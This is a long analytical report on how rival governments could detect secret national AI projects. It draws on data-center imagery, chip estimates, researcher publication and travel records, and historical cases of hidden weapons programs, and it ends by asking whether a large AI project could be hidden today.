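
Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, counted only three Chinese sites among the 86 in the database in September. This is partly because China has fewer chips, so even a perfect search would find mostly sites outside China. Epoch AI's ownership data attribute 1.12 million of the 20.2 million H100e to China, less than 6 percent, though its smuggling study implies a figure closer to two million.

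Still, the search has probably been less thorough in China. By November, Epoch AI had named at least five Chinese sites, which together held an estimated 337,000 H100e. That is between a sixth and a third of China's total, depending on which total is used, compared with almost half worldwide.

Much of this shortfall comes from how analysts search. Epoch AI began with American sites, and it depends on news and online permits, which are less available in many other countries. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find data centers from images alone. Epoch AI also deliberately withholds some of what it knows, and its older dataset, *GPU Clusters*, includes Chinese clusters only in anonymized form.

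People who search Chinese sources find more. In July 2025 Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. It found plans for dozens of data centers in the western deserts (39 according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*). The documents also gave the number of restricted Nvidia chips the developers wanted, which no image could have shown, but the plans don't prove that anyone had the chips. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* traces several of the large clusters, including Horinger, from public information. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, already has about 89 data centers according to Forkast, though many of them are probably not for AI.

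Secrecy matters more for some individual projects. TechNode (2026) reported on July 21 that Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt-class data center using only Chinese chips, and that part of it was already running. Tom's Hardware noted that neither the location nor the construction timeline was public. If the site took as long to build as comparable American ones, it had been visible from above for a year or more before the public heard about it from a news report.

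DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab became known much earlier. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, reports of the project go back to the summer of 2026, more than a year before it could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The information came from people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

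### What a roof hides

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the type and number of chips are hard to determine. The Federation of American Scientists replies that analysts can still use images to verify construction and roughly estimate capacity. Both points hold for the Chinese sites, where Epoch AI's power estimates are fairly stable but the amount of computing they imply depends heavily on a guess about the chips.

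| Site | IT power (MW) | Estimated H100e | H100e per MW | Chips assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 | Nvidia H20 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| OpenAI, Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |

The site described in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* has almost the same power as Horinger but less than half the estimated computing capacity. If Alibaba had filled it with Abilene's chips, its estimated capacity would be more than six times as high. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that on November 6, 2026, the estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because the analysts had revised their guess about the chips inside. The site's power figure barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts.

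Satellite images also can't show how many racks are empty. For some of Horinger's buildings, Epoch AI multiplies the planned capacity by 76 percent, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone. The rate in any one building could be quite different.

The user of a data center is often a guess too. A week before the Wuhu revision, Epoch AI changed the owner of the chips at VNET's site in Ulanqab from VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)". Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance only as a possible owner and user.

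For an observer worried about the next frontier model, a data center's purpose matters most and is the hardest thing to see. DeepSeek intends to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips into its Ulanqab site, which would be one of the largest known clusters of such chips. TechNode (2026) reported in September, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company plans to use them to answer users' requests and not for training. A data center built for training could look the same from orbit, and DeepSeek could later switch the site to training without altering anything outside.

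Thermal images, which record heat, are better at showing whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a working data center would stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. They think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. SynMax tested thermal imaging with a drone in Vineland, New Jersey. One 50-megawatt unit had cooling equipment across its roof and a reported start date of October 2025, but the whole roof was cold, so the unit was not yet running.

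Drones are of little use for observing a site in Inner Mongolia, but satellites can also take thermal images. SatVu, a British company, launched its thermal satellite HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises that customers can detect the moment a data center goes live, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

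Analysts are also limited by which ordinary images they can get. Free low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting, and can show cleared land. Counting fans requires a resolution of 30 centimeters or better, and images that sharp are available only irregularly and can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Governments can also restrict access. In March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through one of its systems. A similar decision would affect analysts who study data centers less, since they can also buy images from Europe's Airbus and use free ones from the European Sentinel-2 satellites.

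### What Beijing can learn about American sites

Chinese analysts often don't need to search for American data centers, because Epoch AI publishes coordinates, dates and estimates for the sites. They can also read the underlying documents. For Abilene, these include an air permit application with blueprints and a state filing that gives the expected completion date of the data halls in Building 2. In Memphis, the utility published a satellite image with its own labels on two of the Colossus substations.

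Developers try to keep projects quiet at first, often by working through holding companies with obscure names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, reports in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that it still found more than 500 planned American sites. A plan can appear in these records before anyone clears the land, so Beijing may get even more warning than the 16 months at Abilene.

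Opposition from residents makes more information public. In April 2025, aerial photographs taken for critics of Colossus showed 35 gas turbines, though xAI had permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Gas turbines also produce nitrogen oxides, which a satellite can measure. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour, to detect emissions from the power plant that supplies Colossus 2. Anyone in China can download TEMPO's data, but the instrument does not cover China. The method also works only for data centers that get their power from a large gas plant nearby.

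Companies tell investors things that satellite images can't show. In late July 2026, images of Abilene showed that Buildings 5 to 8 had roofs, but not whether any were running. On September 10, an Oracle executive said on an earnings call that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to the customer. Chinese analysts could read the transcript. They would have a harder time with sites where an AI company rents only part of the capacity from a cloud provider, because those contracts are often secret.

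## What do the movements and publications of researchers reveal?

A data center needs people who know how to use it, and researchers leave public traces when they sign papers, list their employers and travel to conferences. Counts of these traces show fairly well where a country's research capacity is growing, but not what a particular team is doing now. Some analysts also watch for traces that end, such as when a scientist stops publishing, but these gaps are much harder to interpret.

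### Counting authors

Most trackers rely on the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective in AI. Analysts take a sample of its authors, look up their education and employers, and treat the country of the first degree as the country of origin. In the best-known count, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the share of authors from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022. The share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

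The Economist repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2025. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of the presenting researchers had begun their careers in China, and that nearly 70 percent of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed there. Most of the increase since 2019 had happened by 2022, before DeepSeek existed. MacroPolo's tracker was therefore an early sign of China's rise, although it couldn't show which company would catch up, or when.

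The conference has also grown, from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 5,290 in 2025, according to KrASIA, so its authors are a less exclusive group than they were. MacroPolo (2019) acknowledged that one conference is an incomplete measure of talent. It is especially incomplete for secret work. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) lists 643 NeurIPS papers from Tsinghua University between 2021 and 2024, but only nine from an academy of the state-owned missile maker CASIC. The academy may do little advanced research, or it may publish little of what it does.

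Counts of all AI researchers contradict each other. According to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. A Stanford study summarized by Fortune (2026) puts the United States ahead of every other country "by far". The two probably count different people, since the Stanford figure includes developers, many of whom never publish. A government that planned to act once China had more researchers would first have to decide whom to count as a researcher.

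### Following careers

Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample and found 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were then working at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for China and three were in other countries.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Hoover Institution study, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, to look up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found past or present employers for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had only been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point, most for just a year. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that covered two more papers and 356 authors. The share with entirely Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 53.5 percent.

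Some of the career histories in the first study look wrong. It lists a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company in New Jersey among the current employers of DeepSeek's authors. It also records repeated moves between China and the United States under the name of DeepSeek's founder, Wenfeng Liang, but published accounts of his career mention none. OpenAlex has probably mixed up people with the same name. Such mistakes are more likely to add a false foreign employer than to remove a real one, so the true share who never left China may be higher than 55 percent.

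Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then loses them. This seems to contradict the 87 who stayed, but Zegart and Johnston sampled people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, a group that naturally includes many who returned to China. Their data are good evidence that China can staff a leading laboratory mostly with people it trained itself. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is the better guide to the share of Chinese researchers who leave the United States, though it includes only people who were already there in 2019.

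### How old the data are

| Source | What it records | Public by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | papers submitted in May 2022 | about the end of 2023 | about 19 months |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | moves between 2019 and 2025 | December 2025 | up to six years |
| Zegart and Johnston | papers from January 2024 to January 2025 | April 2025 | 3 to 15 months |
| Hoover Institution update | latest paper from April 2026 | June 2026 | about 2 months |
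| Main US survey of foreign students | arrivals in one autumn | November of the next year | about 14 months |

The research behind a conference paper is older still, since the authors had to do it before they could submit it.

The DeepSeek study was quick because the company named its contributors. Anyone could have looked up the 86 people credited on its first paper as early as January 2024, a year before R1 made the company famous, but the analysts did not yet know whose careers would be worth checking.

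Job advertisements are faster, because anyone can read them the day they appear. But they show whom an employer wants to hire, not whether it succeeds, and an employer with something to hide can recruit privately.

### What a move indicates

Changes in where students go affect a country's research capacity only years later, because a doctorate takes about five years. Chinese enrollment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, as Simon (2026) notes in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. According to the Stanford study, the flow of AI researchers into the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, though more still arrive than leave. This is compatible with 87 of 100 staying, because most researchers already in the country can stay while far fewer join them. The total then shrinks slowly.

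Analysts who look only at a total can also miss the few moves that matter most. The fact that a tenth of the group had returned would have given them no reason to worry, but one of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company released Kimi K3 in 2026.

Most moves are weak evidence of a government's plans, because researchers also move for pay or because of immigration rules. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* describes competitive salaries, funding and relocation packages in China, and funding cuts and stricter immigration policy in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang also cite visa delays, suspicion of Chinese scientists and the chance to do leading research at home.

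Comparing AI with other sciences helps to separate these causes, because scientists in every field face much the same visa rules. Sheehan and Zhuang cite studies that found a sharp rise in departures of Chinese-origin researchers across many disciplines, but in their own AI sample, the share who stayed was close to the 90 percent long normal for Chinese PhDs. These data therefore show no sign that Beijing was pulling AI researchers home unusually fast. If Beijing were gathering people for a large project, they would probably leave several universities and companies for the same few employers, and national totals would not show such moves.

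### Travel limits on Chinese staff

China has tightened the rules for its AI researchers in several steps. On February 28, 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States (relayed by Taipei Times, 2025). The Decoder noted that this was guidance, not a formal ban. The next month, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of key employees (relayed by NDTV). According to The Decoder, it was unconfirmed whether the company or the government had ordered this.

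On May 26, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The authorities choose these people for their strategic value rather than their seniority or employer, according to Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*. In late September, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval.

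Separate rules took effect on September 15, two months after China published them. They allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The political scientist Chong Ja Ian said outsiders will learn only from actual cases how broadly China applies the rules.

These travel limits show whom Beijing considers valuable, but they are poor evidence of a hidden breakthrough. Officials worried about leaks, but they also worried that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips. They may simply want to keep companies and staff from moving abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in April 2026 they ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, and blocked Manus's co-founders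 from leaving the country. China had restricted travel by academics and executives of state-owned companies for years before it extended the limits to private AI companies.

Chinese companies have also kept publishing. DeepSeek's V4 paper appeared in April 2026, more than a year after the first travel warnings, and Moonshot released K3's weights that July. If the same researchers stopped both publishing and traveling, secrecy would be a more plausible explanation. Their absence from a conference abroad would be weaker evidence of secrecy, because American visa problems also keep some researchers away. The organizers of NeurIPS 2025 added a second site in Mexico City partly for this reason.

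### Papers that appear late

Western laboratories have also become less open, mostly for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad.

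An analyst in Beijing who only counted Google's papers would probably have missed the embargo. Google was still the second-largest source of authors at NeurIPS 2025, according to KrASIA, and the deadline for those papers came a month after the newspaper's report. The embargo affects particular topics, so the analyst would have to compare, for example, Google's papers on training methods with its papers on medicine. Even then, a gap in publication of less than six months would mean nothing, because Google routinely delays such papers.

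### Flerov and the missing fission papers

The most famous inference from silence comes from the Second World War. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. The American journal *Physical Review* printed their short report that July. In early 1942 Flerov, then an air force lieutenant stationed in Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded.

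Flerov found no response, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb*. American papers on fission had stopped, and the best-known physicists in the field had disappeared from the journals. He concluded that the research had become secret because the Americans were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

Flerov was right, but he noticed the missing fission papers almost two years after American physicists started to withhold them in the spring of 1940. They did so voluntarily, to keep the results from Germany, and President Roosevelt did not approve a major research effort until October 1941. If Flerov had drawn the same conclusion in late 1940, he would have been wrong about the project.

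Besides his letter, Moscow had secret British reports on the bomb, which Soviet spies had obtained in the autumn of 1941. In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume, but it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

The absence of fission papers from journals was stronger evidence of a bomb program than the absence of particular physicists. Many American physicists had stopped publishing because they had gone to work on radar, which was also secret but had nothing to do with a bomb. By contrast, physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 and had no obvious reason to lose interest all at once.

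### How often silence would be a false alarm

AI researchers often have innocent reasons for going quiet. They change jobs, start companies, work on products, fail to get results or have papers rejected. Nobody has measured how often this happens. To illustrate why it matters with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a government has made a line of research secret. Suppose also that each group in that field has a 90 percent chance of going quiet if the research is secret, and a 10 percent chance in an ordinary year. If one group goes quiet, the chance that the research is secret rises to only about 8 percent.

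| What an observer sees | Chance of seeing it if the work is secret | Chance of seeing it otherwise | Resulting probability of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group goes quiet | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Five groups go quiet, with no possible shared innocent cause | 59% | 0.001% | 99.8% |
| Five groups go quiet, with a 2% chance of a shared innocent cause | 59% | about 2% | 23% |

One quiet group is therefore a false alarm about eleven times out of twelve. Five groups going quiet at once is almost conclusive only if one ignores the small chance that something harmless silenced them all, such as a new conference rule or a fashion for a different method. Hannas and colleagues list the "disappearance" of significant researchers as an indicator, but based on this calculation, analysts should probably look for whole fields that go quiet before they worry about individuals.

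An observer could compare competitors to distinguish state secrecy from commercial caution. A company that stops publishing to protect its products does so for its own reasons and on its own schedule, and it usually still advertises what its models can do. If rival companies and university groups all stopped publishing on one topic within a few months, a government order would be a more likely explanation, especially if they kept publishing on other topics. Patents could help a little, because applications normally become public after 18 months unless a government keeps them secret. But many AI companies prefer to keep their methods as trade secrets, so a lack of patents is weak evidence of state secrecy.

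Flerov also had the advantage that physicists had published almost everything before 1940, which made the change easy to see. Chinese analysts lack this advantage today because the leading American AI companies already keep most of their training methods private for commercial reasons. If Washington made those methods secret, the public record might hardly change. Chinese companies still publish more of theirs, so American analysts have a better chance of noticing if the companies stop.

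## How long did earlier secret state programs stay hidden?

Earlier secret programs stayed hidden for a few weeks to sixteen years, depending partly on which event counts as the start. In this table, "confirmed" means outsiders had convincing evidence, even if they kept it to themselves.

| Program | Started | First outside suspicion | Confirmed | Public | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
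| Soviet atomic bomb | September 1942 | 1947 at the latest | September 19, 1949 | September 23, 1949 | radioactive debris from the first test |
| Biopreparat, Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1979 at the latest | October 1989 | 1992 | a defector |
| Natanz, Iranian enrichment plant | about 2000 | before August 2002 | February 2003 | August 2002 | exiles, then satellite images and inspectors |
| Al-Kibar, Syrian reactor | about 2001 | 2005 | spring 2007 | April 2008 | photographs from inside the building |
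| Fordow, Iranian enrichment plant | 2006 or 2007 | unclear | 2009 | September 2009 | Western intelligence, methods still secret |
| Sunway exascale supercomputer, China | record run in March 2021 | unclear | November 2021 | October 2021 | anonymous sources, then scientific papers |
| Chinese lithography prototype | about 2019, finished in early 2025 | unclear | no official confirmation | December 2025 | people who knew the project |

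### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Burr (2009), a collection of declassified American documents, shows how the United States found out. On September 3, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive particles on its filters. On September 9, the CIA's director reported "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific to President Truman. More flights, rainwater samples and laboratory tests had confirmed the test by September 19. Truman announced it on September 23, so the observation lag was at most 25 days.

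American forecasts were much worse. They gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, though they allowed that mid-1950 was possible. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date on September 20, 1949, a day after air force scientists had concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb. The analysts had not considered details that the CIA's own agents had collected about a factory in eastern Germany that made pure calcium for producing uranium metal.

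The quick detection was also partly luck. The air force's sampling network had been running routinely only since that spring, so a test in 1948 might have gone unnoticed. All 111 of the network's earlier alerts had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

### Biopreparat and the anthrax leak

The Soviet biological weapons program stayed hidden much longer. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before signing a treaty banning such weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* dates the founding of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that did much of the research, to 1973.

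Western governments got their first detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons program in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. According to FAS, he revealed that the program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Britain and the United States protested privately in March 1990. They raised the matter up to fifteen more times by July 1991, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that the program existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it publicly in 1992.

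A strong clue had appeared ten years before Pasechnik defected. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which did not belong to Biopreparat, and killed at least 68 people. The National Security Archive, which has published the American documents, traces the first report to a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt that October. American analysts then looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, which they had held for six months without recognizing their importance, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the laboratory.

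Moscow blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, came to find this plausible. He had some reason to doubt Washington's claims, because in the same years it was accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that charge never held up. The argument over Sverdlovsk ended only after Meselson's team visited the city in 1992 and 1993. Tissue samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, and nearly all of them had been downwind of the city's military laboratory.

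*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, so those who defected could describe the research but not how Soviet leaders meant to use the weapons.

### Three nuclear sites

Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar were large construction projects, so they resemble data centers more than a germ laboratory does. At Natanz, Iran was building halls for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. An Iranian exile group announced the site in August 2002, about two years after construction began. American researchers published satellite images that December, and international inspectors visited in February 2003. American intelligence reportedly knew of the site before the exiles announced it. The underlying research had been secret for much longer.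 Iran later acknowledged starting work on centrifuges in 1985.

The American, British and French leaders jointly revealed Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, on September 25, 2009. Iran had told the inspectors about it four days earlier, apparently because it knew it had been caught. American officials said they had watched the site for several years but had only recently become confident of its purpose.

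Syria disguised the building that housed its nuclear reactor. American officials said in April 2008 that they had picked up signs of a joint Syrian and North Korean project in 2005 and found the building on satellite images in 2006. Analysts could not tell what it was because the Syrians had hidden the reactor's distinctive shape behind thin outer walls and a false roof. They identified it in the spring of 2007 from photographs of the interior that Israel had obtained. Israel bombed the reactor that September, about six years after construction had started.

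All three sites came to light before they had produced any nuclear material. Natanz began enriching uranium in 2006 and Fordow around the end of 2011, so other governments had more than two years to respond in each case. Al-Kibar was much closer to operating.

American analysts had good satellite images of the site of China's first nuclear test, but they still misjudged when the test would happen. In August 1964, they concluded from the images that the site, at Lop Nur, could be ready in about two months. They could not see how much nuclear material China had, but they thought it was too little and judged that a test would probably not happen before the end of the year. China had enough, and tested its bomb on October 16.

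### Two Chinese computing projects

The TOP500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, relies on operators to submit their own results. In October 2021 the trade publication The Next Platform reported that two Chinese machines had reached exascale, which means at least a billion billion calculations per second. One of them, a Sunway system, had reportedly done so in March. In November Chinese scientists won a major prize for a simulation on the Sunway machine. Their paper reported a speed above the exascale threshold, although in less precise arithmetic than the TOP500 test requires.

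The operators never submitted either machine to the list. When the American supercomputer Frontier topped it in May 2022, the organizers presented Frontier as the first exascale system, more than a year after the reported Sunway run. Observers mostly attribute China's silence to fear of more sanctions, since Washington had blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing organizations in April 2021. The ranking was a poor signpost because a rival could stay off it by not filling in a form. But the concealment was halfhearted, because the scientists still wanted credit for their work.

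The lithography project was much more secretive. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. Some of the staff worked under false names. If the report is right, the machine had existed for most of a year when the report appeared, and the program for about six years.

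In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology. The prototype probably already existed, but he may still have been right, because it could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to make chips with it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML needed about eighteen years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. Outsiders learned of the Chinese machine late, but they probably still have years before it matters for chip production.

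### Programs that were smaller than feared, or absent

Governments have also overestimated rival programs, so a history of only the hidden ones would wrongly suggest that they should always fear the worst. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. In September 1961, after the first Corona reconnaissance satellites had photographed much of the country, it lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even this was too high, since the real number was probably four. By then, the supposed "missile gap" had influenced a presidential election and American missile production.

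The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on the agency's Soviet analysis, explains the reasoning behind such errors. Analysts leaned toward the worst plausible case because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while they thought an overestimate would only result in more protection than needed. They rarely considered that the Soviet Union might be reacting to what the United States built.

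In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's analysts disagreed, as the Wilson Center notes. In 2004, after the invasion, American investigators concluded that the program had ended in 1991. Suspicious purchases and defectors' reports had exposed real programs elsewhere, but both were misleading in Iraq's case. The CIA thought Iraq was buying aluminum tubes for centrifuges, but they were for artillery rockets. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

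The error followed an earlier one in the opposite direction. Allison and Herzog (2025) recall in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that inspectors had largely missed an extensive Iraqi nuclear program before its discovery in 1991. Having been fooled once, officials were probably quicker to suspect Iraq the second time.

According to Leitenberg, after President Nixon ended the US biological weapons program in 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to convince the Soviets that it was secretly continuing. Washington stopped the deception in 1971. Over the next two decades, Soviet intelligence never found such a program, because none existed. Leitenberg doubts that the false messages influenced the Soviet Union's decision to expand its own program. But a government that already believes its rival is hiding a program is not much reassured when it fails to find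 one.

### What systematic studies find

In *Misestimation* (2014), the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount tried to measure how often estimates of nuclear programs are wrong, which famous cases don't show. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly because of politics and policy.

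Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German assessments from the Cold War and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He writes in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

Part of the explanation may be that the pattern changed around 1960. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, studied American assessments of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons, and found that almost 80 percent of the testable ones were correct. The percentages in Miller's *Online Appendix* imply these numbers of errors:

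| Years | Predicted that a country would seek the bomb | Wrong | Predicted that it would not | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 |

False alarms outnumbered misses by more than four to one in the 1950s, but misses were more common in the 1960s. The studies also count different things. Montgomery and Mount compared countries, while Bollfrass counted individual estimates, many of which were probably easy to get right.

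Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. Better satellites are a weaker explanation, since the first satellites photographed few of the countries where the estimates improved. Photographs also show more about what a country has built than about what its leaders intend.

Analysts were often wrong when they were most certain. In 1957 and 1958 they treated 14 predictions as certain, but only six came true. The problem persists. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials and found that the officials were overconfident and prone to false alarms, though two minutes of training helped noticeably.

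Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for large, complex programs and for programs that relied heavily on imports. British and American intelligence, for example, watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buy nuclear equipment abroad and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Both findings suggest that AI will be hard to track, because China's AI industry is large and has depended on imported chips. Bollfrass found that stricter international inspections made estimates more accurate, but AI has no such inspections.

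None of these studies gives an average delay. Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, draws on eight histories of nuclear and rocket programs and finds that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason governments failed to act. American officials, for instance, knew a good deal about the Israeli and Pakistani bombs but gave other goals priority.

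### How far the comparison with AI goes

The United States could detect the Soviet test from thousands of kilometers away because the explosion put radioactive particles into the air. Training and testing an AI model releases nothing that a plane could collect. In this respect, an AI program is more like Biopreparat, which took a defector to expose.

The inputs to training are more like those of a nuclear program. Allison and Herzog explain that monitors focus on the production of nuclear material because it needs large facilities or releases detectable emissions, while the final assembly of a weapon can be done in a small laboratory. In AI, chips and data centers are visible but better algorithms are not. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also proposes verifying AI agreements through chips, though his plan assumes that countries let inspectors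 in.

The exiles exposed Natanz about two years into construction, more than three years before the plant enriched uranium. A data center built at Abilene's pace could lead to a model release about 22 months after the first earthwork, so with the same two-year delay, observers would discover it two months after the release. Observers now have much less time, though their satellite images are far better than those of 2002.

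The historical cases are a biased sample, because nobody can list the programs that remain secret. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and announced this only in 1993. Other governments had suspected a program since the 1970s, but without the announcement its size might still be in dispute. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in their record. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because intelligence agencies may have found some programs quickly and never said so. In those cases, the public dates make governments look slower than they were.

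Recent cases are especially misleading because only projects that have already come to light can be counted. Both Chinese computing projects became public within a year of the main technical achievement, but that doesn't show that secrets now come out sooner. If a government started a program in 2019 and hid it for as long as the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat, outsiders would find out in 2035.

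## Could a government hide a large AI project today?

A government could probably hide the existence or scale of an AI project from its rivals today by running it inside a data center that outsiders already know about. A new site with computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips would be much harder to hide, though nobody can rule out a hidden one. Spreading the project across many small sites would make each site hard to find, but it would involve more people who might talk.

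### A new hidden site

A hidden site still needs electricity. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers need up to about 130 megawatts, not counting cooling. Over a year, that is roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes use. The power needed depends heavily on the type of chip.

| Capacity | H100 chips | Newer Nvidia chips, as in Abilene | Huawei chips, as at Horinger |
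|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 13 MW | 8 MW | 21 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 130 MW | 81 MW | 210 MW |
| 1 million H100e | 1,300 MW | 810 MW | 2,100 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, even above the 10-megawatt threshold for satellite detection, although the largest would be difficult to hide. They call the range very uncertain because researchers have not studied concealment enough. A site with 100,000 H100e would have about fifty times the capacity DeepSeek used for V3's final training run, but only a tenth of Abilene's. It could train a strong model but would be at a serious disadvantage in a race with the largest American companies.

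Foreign observers also lack some of the tools for finding such a site. A state can keep other countries' aircraft out of its airspace, and only the local utility knows how much power a building uses. Even power records would not show whether a building is a data center, because cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite official data on 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies develop methods to monitor another country's AI computing without its help, which suggests that the institute considers existing methods inadequate.

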